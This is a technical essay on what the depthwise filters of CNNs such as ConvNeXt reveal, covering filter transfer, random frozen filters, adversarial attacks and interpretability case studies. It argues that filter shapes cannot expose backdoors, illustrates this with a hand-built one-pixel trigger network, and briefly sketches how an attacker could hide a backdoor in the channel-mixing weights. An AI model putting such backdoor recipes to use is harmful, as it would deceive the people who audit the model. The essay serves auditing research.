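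The average also does not show which classes the losses come from. ImageNet has 50 test photographs for each of its 1,000 classes, so a loss of 3,150 could mean about three photographs from every class or all 50 from each of 63 classes. The difference may not matter much to a company using the network to sort holiday pictures, but it would matter in a car if one of the 63 classes were "ambulance".

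Babaiee and colleagues report overall accuracy but not which photographs the network classified differently after the replacement. Checking would take little extra work, since computing accuracy already requires an answer for every photograph. A researcher could save the answers from before and after the replacement, then count how many match in each class.

### Freezing the eight and training the rest

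Babaiee and colleagues also trained networks with the eight shapes in place from the start. Training could change each filter's bias but not its pattern. They left out the scale a, reasoning that the next pointwise layer can supply it. This is only approximately true in ConvNeXt, where layer normalisation comes between the two layers and makes each channel's value depend on the scale of the others. Judging by the accuracies, the other weights compensated for this.

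| Network | Ordinary training | Training with extra pretraining | Eight frozen shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 79.7% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 82.5% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 84.3% | 84.9% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 84.5% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.3% | – | 81.8% |

In the extra pretraining, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of images before it sees any labels. In these figures, networks using the eight shapes perform slightly better than ordinarily trained networks in every ConvNeXt size, and slightly worse than networks given the extra pretraining.

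The eight filters reduce accuracy very little, if at all, but there is some doubt about which column makes the fair comparison. Babaiee and colleagues describe their frozen networks as trained from scratch. Lindeberg and colleagues, a team that includes two of the same researchers, later trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny around the eight filters, starting the remaining weights from the pretrained network, and obtained almost the same result, 82.695%. A fully trainable network with the same start averaged 82.794% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.091. If the earlier experiment also used the pretrained start, the eight filters lowered accuracy by a tenth or two of a percentage point, and the apparent gain over ordinary training disappears.

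The later experiment also took the arrangement of its eight fixed filter types from a network trained in the ordinary way. Lindeberg and colleagues matched each filter in a fully trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to one of the eight types, then used that type in the same position in the new network.

Depthwise filters hold only about 1% of the network's weights. When they are frozen, training can still adjust the rest, so the result is less surprising than "thousands of filters replaced by eight" suggests.

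### Moving filters between tasks

In 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues divided ImageNet into man-made and natural classes, trained a network on one half, and transferred its early layers to a network for the other half. They froze the transferred layers and trained the rest. Accuracy dropped as they transferred deeper layers, and many researchers concluded that deep filters are specific to the task they were trained on.

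Babaiee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt Tiny, but transferred only the depthwise filters. A network trained normally on the natural classes reached 86.9% accuracy. It reached the same accuracy when all its depthwise filters were copied from a network trained only on man-made objects and then frozen. Shuffling the transferred filters across layers reduced accuracy to 86.2%, while repeating the filters from the first three layers throughout the network gave 86.9%. So the filters need not come from a network trained on the same kind of object, or even from the same depth.

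The filters were shuffled before the remaining weights were trained, so the pointwise layers could learn to work with the new arrangement. Shuffling the filters of a trained network without retraining it would instead test whether its existing weights depend on which filter is in which position.

The researchers also transferred all 49 convolutional layers of ResNet-50, which uses regular convolutions. It kept 92.5% of its original accuracy, so a network that started at 80% would fall to 74%. Smaller ResNets kept much less. These results are not directly comparable with the ConvNeXt result, because transferring ResNet-50's convolutions freezes nearly everything in it, including the weights that mix channels. This makes the ResNet-50 experiment a harder test of reuse but a less clean test of spatial filters.

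When Babaiee and colleagues transferred only the pointwise layers in Femto, a small version of ConvNeXt, training went badly. On Food-101, a collection of food photographs, ordinary training reached 87.6%. Freezing pointwise layers learned on the same photographs and training the rest from scratch gave 63.6%. Task-specific mixing cannot explain this drop, since the task had not changed. The researchers suspect that the pointwise weights depend so closely on the rest of the network that training cannot easily rebuild the missing parts.

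They then moved depthwise filters between seven datasets. The table shows some of their results for Femto, and results for the eight shapes from the later paper. Pets contains cat and dog breeds, Flowers contains flower species, and STL-10 contains animals and vehicles.

| Source of the depthwise filters | Pets | Flowers | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3,680 | 2,040 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
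| Learned during ordinary training | 36.3% | 66.0% | 80.4% | 96.9% |
| Frozen, from the same dataset | 52.4% | 69.1% | 82.7% | 97.1% |
| Frozen, from Food-101 | 61.9% | 71.6% | 83.9% | 97.0% |
| Frozen, from ImageNet | 56.0% | 73.2% | 83.2% | 97.1% |
| Frozen, the eight shapes | 66.4% | 77.7% | 83.1% | 96.3% |

Filters learned on Food-101, a dataset of meal pictures, work better for classifying images in Pets than filters learned on Pets itself. Babaiee and colleagues take this as evidence that the filters are general and that larger, more varied datasets produce better ones. The reverse transfer supports them, as frozen filters from Pets cut accuracy on Food-101 from 87.3% to 78.2%. The filters' quality therefore matters even when all the other weights can adapt.

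The large gains on Pets may come from freezing weights, whatever the filters' shapes. With fewer than 4,000 training photographs, a network easily memorises its examples, and any frozen weights leave it less freedom to do so. Reusing filters already learned on Pets raised accuracy by 16 points, and even filters from the tiny Flowers dataset gave 45.2%, compared with 36.3% from ordinary training. Neither paper froze random filters on the same datasets, which would be needed to separate this benefit from the benefit of good shapes.

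### Random filters that nobody trains

In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze every spatial filter at its random starting values and trained the rest of each network. On ImageNet, most of the networks lost between 3.2 and 8.2 percentage points of accuracy. The exception, ResNet-18, lost 35.3.

The networks that coped have pointwise layers after their spatial convolutions, and ResNet-18 does not. If several filters Rₘ run over the same map X and a pointwise layer adds the results with weights wₘ, then

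Σₘ wₘ · (Rₘ ∗ X) = (Σₘ wₘ Rₘ) ∗ X

Mixing the outputs has the same effect as running one new filter, the weighted sum of the old ones. For example, neither of the one-row filters (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 1) looks like an edge detector, but half of the second minus half of the first is (−½, 0, ½), the centred difference that responds to vertical edges. With nine linearly independent 3×3 filters, a pointwise layer can build any 3×3 filter.

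In a depthwise layer each channel has only one filter, so this works only across channels that carry the same content. An earlier pointwise layer can copy the same content to several channels. The network then uses up channels to obtain filter shapes it does not have.

To test the explanation, Gavrikov and Keuper put a pointwise layer after every spatial convolution in ResNet-18d, a close relative of ResNet-18, with no normalisation or nonlinear function in between. They also enlarged each spatial layer to give the pointwise layer more maps to combine. Each ImageNet result comes from a single run.

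| Maps available for mixing | Random frozen filters | Learned filters |
|---|---|---|
| No added pointwise layer | 37.85% | 72.60% |
| Same number as before | 61.28% | 71.82% |
| 8 times as many | 71.30% | 71.88% |
| 64 times as many | 72.46% | 71.94% |
| 128 times as many | 72.31% | Too large to run |

With enough mixing, random filters come within 0.14 points of the original trainable network. On CIFAR-10, where Gavrikov and Keuper averaged four runs, the random filters scored slightly higher, at 91.89% against 91.60%. The advantage of learned filters grows with filter size. Training concentrates most of the variation of a 9×9 filter near its centre, whereas random weights vary equally everywhere, and sums of random filters never became as sharp as the learned ones. Still, enough extra mixing closed the gap on CIFAR-10 for sizes up to 9×9.

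In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) ran the test closest to the depthwise networks in the surveys. They froze the random 8×8 depthwise filters of ConvMixer and trained its pointwise layers. On ImageNet, this network performed only slightly worse than the fully trained version at every depth they tried. Freezing random pointwise layers and training the depthwise filters gave far worse results. Frozen random filters also worked on a task that seems to depend entirely on position. The researchers scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, and the network with frozen filters learned to put them back almost as well as a fully trained one.

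Accuracy dropped sharply when Cazenavette and colleagues gave every channel of a ResNet the same nine random 3×3 filters, instead of a different random nine for each channel. They attribute this to similar filters responding to the same range of detail. That explanation is incomplete if the pointwise layer directly follows the filters, because weighted sums of nine linearly independent 3×3 filters can produce any other 3×3 filter. Some of these sums probably need very large weights, which are hard to reach in training, and every channel has the same difficulty when the filters are shared. The network failed completely when the researchers used filters that only copied each pixel, which kept positions from mixing.

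These findings weaken one argument for the master key filters hypothesis. Good performance with transferred filters does not show that their shapes are special, because thousands of random filters often perform nearly as well. The eight-filter result is stronger evidence, because a network restricted to a handful of shapes cannot rely on variety, and shared random filters did badly under a similar restriction. But that test of random filters used 3×3 filters in a ResNet. Training ConvNeXt around eight random frozen filters would settle whether the eight shapes are special, but Babaiee and colleagues used random filters only in the test without retraining.

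### Filters written as formulas

If learned filters are Gaussians and their derivatives, formulas should be able to replace them. Lindeberg and colleagues modelled six of the eight filters as a small difference operator applied to a Gaussian blur, Filter 8 as a blur alone, and Filter 7 with a sharpening formula. They chose the width of the blur in six ways and put each set of formulas into a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny without retraining it.

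Accuracy ranged from 60.97% to 65.70%, at least 11 points below the 76.7% that the eight extracted shapes had kept. The best set matched how widely each learned filter's weights spread around its centre. A set chosen to minimize the squared difference between the formula's weights and the learned weights reached only 62.33%, so a closer numerical fit to the filters gave a worse copy of the network. Similarity scores used to decide that a formula "explains" a filter are likely to have the same problem.

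With the best formulas held fixed, training the other weights brought accuracy back to 82.545%, a quarter of a point below the fully trainable network. The gain came from the other weights adapting to the formulas. Training the blur widths as well added only 0.06 points.

Other researchers dispense with learned filter shapes from the outset. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, build every spatial filter from a Gaussian g of width σ and its derivatives. Up to second order, such a filter has the form

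w = C₀g + σ(C₁gₓ + C₂g_y) + σ²(C₃gₓₓ + C₄gₓ_y + C₅g_yy)

where the subscripts of g mark derivatives and training chooses the numbers C. On STL-10, one of these networks reached 89.36% with 2.1 million parameters. Three established networks with 11 million each reached between 88.52% and 91.49%.

This design makes it possible to prove something about the network's behaviour, because when an object doubles in size, a Gaussian derivative filter of twice the width gives a corresponding response. Perzanowski and Lindeberg run copies of the network with the same learned numbers at several widths, then combine their outputs so that the answer does not depend on the object's size. They trained on objects of one size and tested on sizes from half to double that, a test ordinary networks usually fail. On small pictures of clothing, accuracy was 94.3% at the training size and nearly the same at other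 sizes, apart from a small drop for the smallest objects.

The proof applies to continuous images, so it holds only approximately on a pixel grid, and it does not show whether the answer is correct. An auditor could still use it to support a claim about resized objects. That claim depends on the whole design, including the shared numbers and the way the copies are combined, so finding Gaussian derivatives in an ordinary ConvNeXt would not support it.

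### Equal accuracy, unequal resistance to attack

Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs can react differently to altered ones. Cazenavette and colleagues tested this with the fast gradient sign method, a simple adversarial attack. For an image x with correct label y, the attacker computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂Loss / ∂x)

The attack moves each pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. In the CIFAR-10 tests of ResNets, ε was 1/255, a single brightness step in a standard image file. Networks with frozen random filters withstood this attack clearly better than fully trained ones, although their accuracy on unaltered images was slightly lower. The difference disappeared when both kinds of network received adversarial training.

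The researchers smoothed ConvMixer's random filters before training the rest of the network. Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall, and accuracy under the strongest attack they tried rose by more than a quarter in relative terms. Testing only on unaltered images would not have revealed this difference between the smoothed and unsmoothed networks.

The effect does not always go in the same direction. On CIFAR-10, Gavrikov and Keuper found that with 16 or 32 times as many maps to mix, random frozen filters roughly matched the original network on clean images but did slightly worse under attack. With still more mixing, they did better. Gavrikov and Keuper consider these gains mainly of academic interest, because the gains do not compare with those from adversarial training and would probably not hold up against a determined attacker.

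## Why filter shapes do not determine what a network does

When researchers freeze a network's spatial filters, the remaining weights can still learn almost any task. This puts a limit on what anyone can learn from filter shapes, and a short argument makes the limit exact:

1. Suppose a person or a program examines only the shapes of a network's filters, including the layer and channel of each, and reports whether the network contains a backdoor.
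2. Suppose also that two networks have the same shapes in the same places, and only one of them contains a backdoor.
3. The examiner sees the same thing in both cases and has no grounds for giving different reports.
4. Whatever the report is, it is wrong about one of the two networks.

The same reasoning applies to spurious cues, unequal error rates or any other property an auditor cares about. A better program or a more experienced examiner would not help. The only premise open to doubt is that such pairs of networks exist, and a very small example can show that they do.

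### Two filters and three networks

Suppose a greyscale image has four rows and four columns, with brightness 10 in the two left columns and 50 in the two right columns. A network copies this image into two channels. It runs the horizontal difference filter from the earlier six-pixel example on one copy, which gives a response h. On the other copy it runs the vertical version, which takes half the difference between the pixel below and the pixel above and gives a response v. At each of the four central positions, where the filters have a complete patch, h is 20 and v is 0.

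A pointwise layer followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, then computes five channels:

p₁ = ReLU(h), p₂ = ReLU(−h), p₃ = ReLU(v), p₄ = ReLU(−v), p₅ = ReLU(h + v − 20)

Adding p₁ and p₂ gives the strength of an upright edge, whichever side is brighter. Adding p₃ and p₄ does the same for a level edge. A second pointwise layer multiplies each of the five channels by its own weight and adds the results to get a score at each position. The network averages this score over the four positions and outputs "upright" if the average is positive and "level" if it is negative.

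The table shows three networks that differ only in these last five weights. In the final column, one pixel of the image (third row, second column) has changed from 10 to 50.

| Network | Weights on p₁ to p₅ | Original image | One pixel changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, −1, −1, 0 | 20, "upright" | 10, "upright" |
| B | −1, −1, 1, 1, 0 | −20, "level" | −10, "level" |
| C | 1, 1, −1, −1, −4 | 20, "upright" | −10, "level" |

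Networks A and B have identical filters but produce opposite outputs. However, B mislabels every straight edge, so a single test image would reveal its fault.

Network C differs from A only in its weight on p₅, and is much harder to catch. If an image contains only brightness 10 and 50 and has a single straight edge, either upright or level, then h or v is zero at every position. Their sum never exceeds 20, so p₅ stays at zero and A and C give exactly the same score. Changing the one pixel makes h and v both equal 20 at the position just above it. This raises p₅ to 20 there, and C's weight of −4 takes 80 off the score. The fifth channel therefore works like a backdoor that has no effect until a particular mark appears.

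In this example even the exact filter weights are the same, so reading them more precisely would not help. Larger networks can also share filter shapes but do different things. Babaiee and colleagues trained one classifier for flowers and another for breeds of cats and dogs, using the same eight frozen filter shapes. An auditor could tell those two apart by their labels, but Guth and Ménard's networks with fixed spatial filters are more troubling because some had learned true labels and others had memorised random ones.

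### How much the shapes leave open

ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 28.6 million parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Model card for convnextv2_tiny.fcmae_ft_in1k*. Of these, 324,576 are depthwise weights, about 1.1% of the total. The pointwise layers in the network's blocks hold 25.9 million weights, about 90%.

The imbalance is greatest in the last stage, where each block has 37,632 spatial weights in its depthwise filters and 4,718,592 mixing weights in its pointwise layers, about 125 times as many.

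A filter's shape name contains only part of the information in its 49 weights. Three bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions, are enough to identify one of eight shapes, so the names for all 6,624 filters contain at most 19,872 bits, or about 2.5 kilobytes.

The real figure is lower because some names are easy to guess, above all the narrow blur, which Lindeberg and colleagues matched to 63% of the filters. If pᵢ is the share of filters with shape i, the average information in a name is

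−Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ ≈ 1.8 bits

This comes to roughly 12,000 bits for the whole network, about as much as 250 words of plain text. The pointwise weights take up 52 megabytes when stored at 16 bits each.

These counts show how much the filter shapes leave undetermined, but they are a poor guide to which weights matter. Networks A and C differ in a single number, while many of the 25.9 million pointwise weights could probably change slightly without affecting any answer. There are few depthwise filters, but replacing them with random ones without retraining reduces accuracy to chance. Even so, inspecting them reveals little about whether a network is sound if faulty networks have much the same filters.

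### Brightness and the residual connection

Some claims do follow from a filter's weights alone. As in the first worked example, a filter K whose weights k sum to zero ignores any brightness c added to every pixel of an image X:

K ∗ (X + c) = K ∗ X + c · Σk = K ∗ X

Naming a filter's shape doesn't establish that the filter ignores uniform brightness, because the name leaves out any constant offset in the weights. Lindeberg and colleagues found that all eight extracted filters sum to zero, but their extraction procedure forced this result. Even the narrow blur sums to zero, although a true Gaussian blur sums to one. If a learned 7×7 derivative had an extra 0.02 in each of its 49 weights, someone viewing a picture of it might not notice, but the weights would sum to 0.98 and the filter would pass on almost all of the brightness. To show that a filter ignores brightness, an auditor has to add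 up its actual weights.

Suppose the auditor does so, and every depthwise filter in the network sums to exactly zero. It is tempting to conclude that the network ignores uniform brightness, but the residual connection carries the brightness past the filters. When a block's input x becomes brighter by c and the correction F(x) stays the same, the output is

(x + c) + F(x + c) = x + F(x) + c

and all of c reaches the next block. Take one row of the small image, with brightness 10, 10, 50 and 50. The horizontal difference filter gives 20 at the two middle positions. Adding the input gives 30 and 70, which average 50. If every pixel becomes brighter by 100, the filter still gives 20, but the sums are now 130 and 170, and they average 150. A final layer that answers "night" below 100 and "day" above it would change its answer, although the network's only spatial filter ignores uniform brightness.

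The cancellation also fails near the borders of a map. ConvNeXt pads each map with zeros before the depthwise step so that the output has the same size as the input. Adding a constant to the map does not change those zeros, so the terms no longer cancel where the filter overlaps the padding. When the input photograph is 224 pixels wide, the maps in the last stage are 7×7, and a 7×7 filter overlaps the padding at 48 of the 49 positions.

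A check on the weights could still support a claim about the whole network if it covered a layer that everything must pass through. ConvNeXt's first layer, a 4×4 convolution that Liu and colleagues call the patchify stem, is such a layer. It has non-overlapping patches and no residual connection around it. If the weights leading to each of its 96 output channels summed to zero, adding the same amount to every pixel would not change the stem's output or anything after it. An auditor would only need to check those 96 sums and confirm that no pixel had reached the maximum brightness. However, trained weights are unlikely to cancel exactly, and later layers can amplify a small remainder.

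Small changes to individual pixels allow a similar calculation. If no input value changes by more than ε, a filter's response changes by at most

ε · Σ|k|

For the horizontal derivative among the eight shapes, Lindeberg and colleagues give Σ|k| as 4.44. The bound for a learned filter also depends on its scale, which the shape leaves out, and extending the bound to the network requires the pointwise weights and the normalisation steps. Multiplying such bounds from block to block soon gives a limit so high that it would rule out hardly any attack. Even if each block could at most double a change, 18 blocks could multiply it by 2¹⁸, or 262,144.

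### Layers in combination

All eight shapes line up with the rows and columns of the image or have no direction. Someone reading the list might expect the network to be bad at detecting diagonal edges. But as Lindeberg and colleagues point out, a weighted sum of the horizontal and vertical derivatives gives the derivative in any direction φ:

∂_φ = cos φ · ∂ₓ + sin φ · ∂_y

A 45-degree derivative filter is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical one, each weighted by about 0.71. The pointwise layer supplies these weights, so the filters don't show which directions matter to the network.

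A sum of filters can also detect a different kind of pattern from the filters it combines. The one-row filters (0, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 0) each compare a pixel with one neighbour. Subtracting the second from the first gives (1, −2, 1), which outputs zero on a steady slope and responds strongly to a thin line. As with random frozen filters, this works only when several channels carry similar content, so a layer can do this, but a particular network may not.

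Stacking layers extends the range further. The first-order differences of a single layer cannot add up to a mixed second derivative, which compares the two diagonals of a 3×3 patch. Lindeberg and colleagues suggest testing it as a ninth filter. But a horizontal difference in one layer followed by a vertical difference in the next produces exactly this pattern, with ¼ in two opposite corners and −¼ in the other two, if the steps in between pass the first result on. So a network might already be using this filter even if it doesn't appear in any inventory.

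Filters also cover a larger area of the image in deeper layers. Neighbouring positions in ConvNeXt's first stage are 4 pixels apart, so a 7×7 filter there spans 28 pixels of the input image. In the last stage they are 32 pixels apart, so a 7×7 filter spans 224 pixels, the full width of a standard input. A filter labelled "horizontal derivative" could therefore compare the two sides of a whisker in the first stage, or the two halves of a scene in the last.

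So far every combination has been linear, meaning that the response to two patterns together is the sum of the responses to each. With nonlinear functions such as the ReLU and GELU, this no longer has to hold. In network C, an upright edge of strength 20 gives p₅ = 0, and so does a level edge of strength 20, but both at the same position give p₅ = 20. A weighted sum of h and v couldn't do this, because its response to both edges would be 0 + 0 = 0. An auditor could measure both filters' responses perfectly and still not learn that the network responds specially to this kind of corner.

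Global response normalisation, which scales each channel by its strength relative to the average channel, creates another kind of interaction between channels. Suppose a layer has two channels, each with strength 10 and relative strength 1. If a sticker in one corner raises the strength of one channel to 30, the average becomes 20 and the other channel's relative strength falls to 0.5. This weakens the second channel everywhere in the image, even though nothing it responds to has changed. When Woo and colleagues removed this normalisation from a pretrained ConvNeXt V2 Base before the final training on labels, accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 84.6% when they kept it.

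### The case for inspecting shapes anyway

Surveying filters can be useful even though their shapes don't determine what a network does. Familiar shapes narrow down the possible explanations of what the network computes, unfamiliar ones stand out, and an auditor who has sorted the spatial filters can concentrate on the weights that mix channels.

This is a good reply as far as it goes. The argument from shared shapes rules out certainty, but shapes could still provide evidence if some were more common in faulty networks than in sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

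odds of a fault after the inspection = odds before × P(finding | fault) / P(finding | no fault)

Suppose, using invented percentages, that one network in ten has a certain fault, and that an anomalous layer, like the one in HorNet Tiny, appears in 6% of faulty networks and 3% of sound ones. Finding an anomalous layer would raise the probability of the fault from 10% to about 18%, which might justify a closer look. Finding none would lower it only to 9.7%. The filter surveys do not give real percentages for backdoors or spurious cues, though Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison of ordinary and adversarially trained networks suggests that some differences in behaviour leave traces in the filters.

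Deliberate backdoors are harder to find by reading filters because the attacker can choose which weights hold them. An attacker could start with a clean network, freeze all its depthwise filters and train only the other weights on altered examples. Those weights can learn an entire task while the filters stay frozen, so they could probably learn one extra rule. The depthwise filters would be identical to those of the clean network, so examining them would not change the odds that the network has a backdoor.

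The argument from shared shapes does not apply when an auditor examines the complete network, because the full set of weights and the network's design together determine its output for every image. The auditor must still find the relevant rule among millions of numbers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can detect certain backdoors. Other backdoors and most accidental faults may be easier to find, and filter shapes can help an auditor interpret the mixing weights when looking for them.

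In Network C, for example, the weight of −4 means nothing to an auditor who does not know what h and v measure. Once the auditor recognises the two difference filters, they can see that the formula for p₅ describes a corner where brightness increases to the right and downwards. They can then ask why a network that classifies straight edges detects such corners, and can construct an image that reverses the network's classification.

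That was possible because the filters ran directly on the image and there were only five weights to read. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, sorting every depthwise filter still leaves almost 99% of the parameters unexamined. Most of the filters also run on channels whose meaning the auditor would first have to work out.

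## Case studies that trace filters to a function

A team at OpenAI tried to work out what the channels mean in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier with regular convolutions that Google researchers built in 2014. They examined thousands of its units and then the weights between them. Their work is the strongest evidence that people can find meaning in weights beyond the first layer. But they interpreted each filter together with the two units it connects, whereas the filter surveys looked only at shapes.

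### Features, circuits and universality

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Networks consist of features that people can understand. A feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer, and often a single unit is enough.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

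"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes a circuit that ends in a unit that responds to cars. The unit's filters have positive weights for window units near the top and for wheel units near the bottom. If the unit detects cars by the arrangement of windows above wheels, an upside-down car should excite it less, which anyone with the network could test.

Olah and colleagues did not expect some of the features they found, such as high-low frequency detectors, which they understood only after studying them. These units respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a contrast that often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

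The third claim in "Zoom In" is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The paper describes its evidence for this as anecdotal. It reports curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well as in InceptionV1, and some of the same low-level features in networks trained to recognise places. It also warns that two units can respond to nearly the same photographs without detecting the same thing. For example, a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would usually be active together.

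### Ten units that respond to curves

The most thorough study concerns ten units in an early layer called 3b. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, chose them because curves are only a small step beyond edges, which most researchers already agreed that networks detect, and because curves are easy to draw. Each unit responds most to curves in one orientation. The researchers wanted to show that the units respond to curves themselves and not to something that accompanies them, that colour and texture make little difference, and that the units have no unrelated second function. They used several kinds of evidence:

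1. They synthesised images that excite each unit. The results were always curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety.
2. They sampled photographs at every level of response from one unit, 3b:379. The strongest responses came from curves in the preferred orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Curves more than 45 degrees away gave the most negative values before the ReLU.
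3. Many of the photographs with the strongest responses showed clocks, so the unit might have been a clock detector. To check, they multiplied each response in the previous layer by its weight and made a picture of what had contributed. The pictures showed curves.
4. They rotated photographs that excited one unit. Its response faded, and the unit for the next orientation took over.
5. They drew curves with different radii and orientations. Some of these simple drawings raised the response to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

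Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly 3b:379 had responded to them. The images with the strongest responses were almost all curves. But strong responses are rare, and the unit is inactive in about 89% of cases. Most of the images Cammarata labelled as curves would come from the much larger group with weak responses or none. A strong response is therefore good evidence of a curve, but a weak response is poor evidence that a curve is absent.

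The researchers argue that strong responses matter more to later layers, so they weighted each response a by how often it occurs, p(a):

contribution of a range of responses = ∫ a · p(a) da

If a unit gives a response of 10 to each of a hundred images and 1,000 to a single image, the hundred weak responses add as much to its total output as the strong one. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total output of 3b:379. The rest came from images in which Cammarata saw no curve or one facing the wrong way.

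Cammarata and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to labelling errors and noisy images. After looking at hundreds of images, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages of curves, and pictures of what contributed to the unit's response showed faint curves he had missed. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because the units with the largest weights leading to 3b:379 themselves detect lines and curves. A picture built from them would tend to contain curves even if the photograph had none.

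Barely visible changes in the orientation or curvature of the drawn curves moved the response of 3b:379 by several standard deviations. The researchers found the same fragility as early as the network's second layer. An auditor who knew only that 3b:379 detects curves would not have predicted this.

### Reading the weights between two units

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains how the team read the connections between units. They first represented each unit by an image synthesised to excite it, much as a programmer gives a variable a meaningful name. They then chose a unit, found the units in an earlier layer with the largest weights to it, and displayed the grid of weights for each pair.

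For the curve detectors, this takes some extra arithmetic. A 1×1 layer first reduces the output of layer 3a to a few channels, and a 5×5 convolution then produces the units in 3b. If Wₘⱼ is the weight from unit j to intermediate channel m, and Vᵢₘ is the 5×5 filter from there to unit i, the combined filter is

Kᵢⱼ = Σₘ Vᵢₘ · Wₘⱼ

This leaves out the ReLU between the two layers. Voss and colleagues call the result expanded weights.

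Olah and colleagues examined the combined filter between a simpler curve detector in 3a and a curve detector in 3b with the same orientation. Its positive weights form an arc, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The unit in 3b therefore responds when short pieces of curve, running in roughly the right direction, lie along a larger curve. If the detector in 3a has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

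As with the derivative filter on a fur channel, the researchers could not have identified this function from the arc's shape alone. They also had to establish what the unit in 3a responds to.

Expanded weights can also be wrong about a connection, because they ignore nonlinear functions. Suppose s measures how much more fine detail there is on the left of a patch than on the right. One unit computes ReLU(s), another computes ReLU(−s), and a boundary detector adds them. Without the ReLUs, the sum is

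s + (−s) = 0

so the expanded weights suggest that s has no effect. With the ReLUs, the sum is the size of s, and the boundary detector responds whichever side has more detail. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in real boundary detectors in InceptionV1.

A unit has far more connections than anyone can inspect, so Voss and colleagues usually looked at the largest weights. They do not know how much of a unit's function depends on the many small weights, where an attacker could hide a backdoor.

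### A curve detector written by hand

If the researchers understood the curve detectors, they should have been able to build some without training. They report the attempt in Cammarata, Goh and colleagues' *Curve Circuits* (2021). According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a publication on AI alignment research, one of the researchers chose the weights without looking at those of the original network. The construction follows the stages that the team had found in InceptionV1:

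1. Striped Gabor filters detect small pieces of edge.
2. Combinations of these form rough line detectors.
3. The rough line detectors feed units for longer lines and small curves.
4. Units for lines and small curves combine into the full curve detectors.

The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but many are rotated versions of others. Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces the amount to be understood by a factor of about fifty. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes the implementation as a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers.

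The handmade curve detectors responded much like InceptionV1's learned ones to drawn curves of many radii and orientations, but handled colours and textures less well. The team had therefore understood how the network assembles curves from lines, but had not reproduced everything that makes its detectors work on photographs. Similar responses to drawings also do not show that InceptionV1 would classify as many photographs correctly with the handmade detectors as with its own.

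Another experiment tested a circuit's effect on the network's final answer. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dogs facing left and dogs facing right, and each inhibits the other before later units combine them. Olah reports that removing a unit for right-facing heads with necks made the network misclassify animals facing right.

### Units with several meanings

Many units respond to several different things. Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Synthesised images show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle feature shared by cats and cars. They call such units polysemantic. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single set of weights covers 25 possible pairs of meanings.

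In InceptionV1, the car detector in one layer feeds several units in the next that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this spreading of features across shared units superposition. They think it happens because a network has more features to represent than it has units.

A small invented example shows how it can work. Suppose a layer has two units. A spaniel gives the responses (1, 0), a terrier gives (0, 1) and a car gives (0.7, 0.7). Each unit responds to one breed and to cars, so both are polysemantic. A later unit can still detect the car by computing

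ReLU(first response + second response − 1)

The car detector then gives 0 for either dog alone and 0.4 for the car. If a spaniel and a terrier appear together, the responses are (1, 1) and the car detector gives 1, although there is no car. Superposition works well only if such combinations are rare in the training images. An auditor who had recognised the three patterns could test the network on photographs that show both dogs.

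In 2017, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, a way to count how many units match a concept that people have named. They collected images in which people had outlined examples of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. For each unit, they marked the places with the strongest 0.5% of its responses, M, and compared these with the outlined places for a concept, L:

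IoU = area covered by both M and L / area covered by M or L

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio is above 0.04. Perfect agreement would give 1, so the threshold allows much mismatch. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, human raters agreed on descriptions for 194 of the 256 units, and they judged the automatic label suitable for 71% of those.

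Network Dissection can only assign labels that are in its collection. One unit in InceptionV1's layer 3b seems to detect whiskers pointing left, but the method matches it most closely to cats. The method would probably give the same label to a unit that responded to whole cats, although the two units would fail on different photographs.

Bau and colleagues also mixed the units of a layer at random without losing any information. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by about 80%. Training therefore tends to line up nameable concepts with single units, even though many units have several meanings.

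### Removing units that are easy to name

If a network relies most on units with clear meanings, removing them should do the most damage. Ari Morcos and colleagues tested one version of this idea in 2018. They measured how strongly each unit favours a single class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

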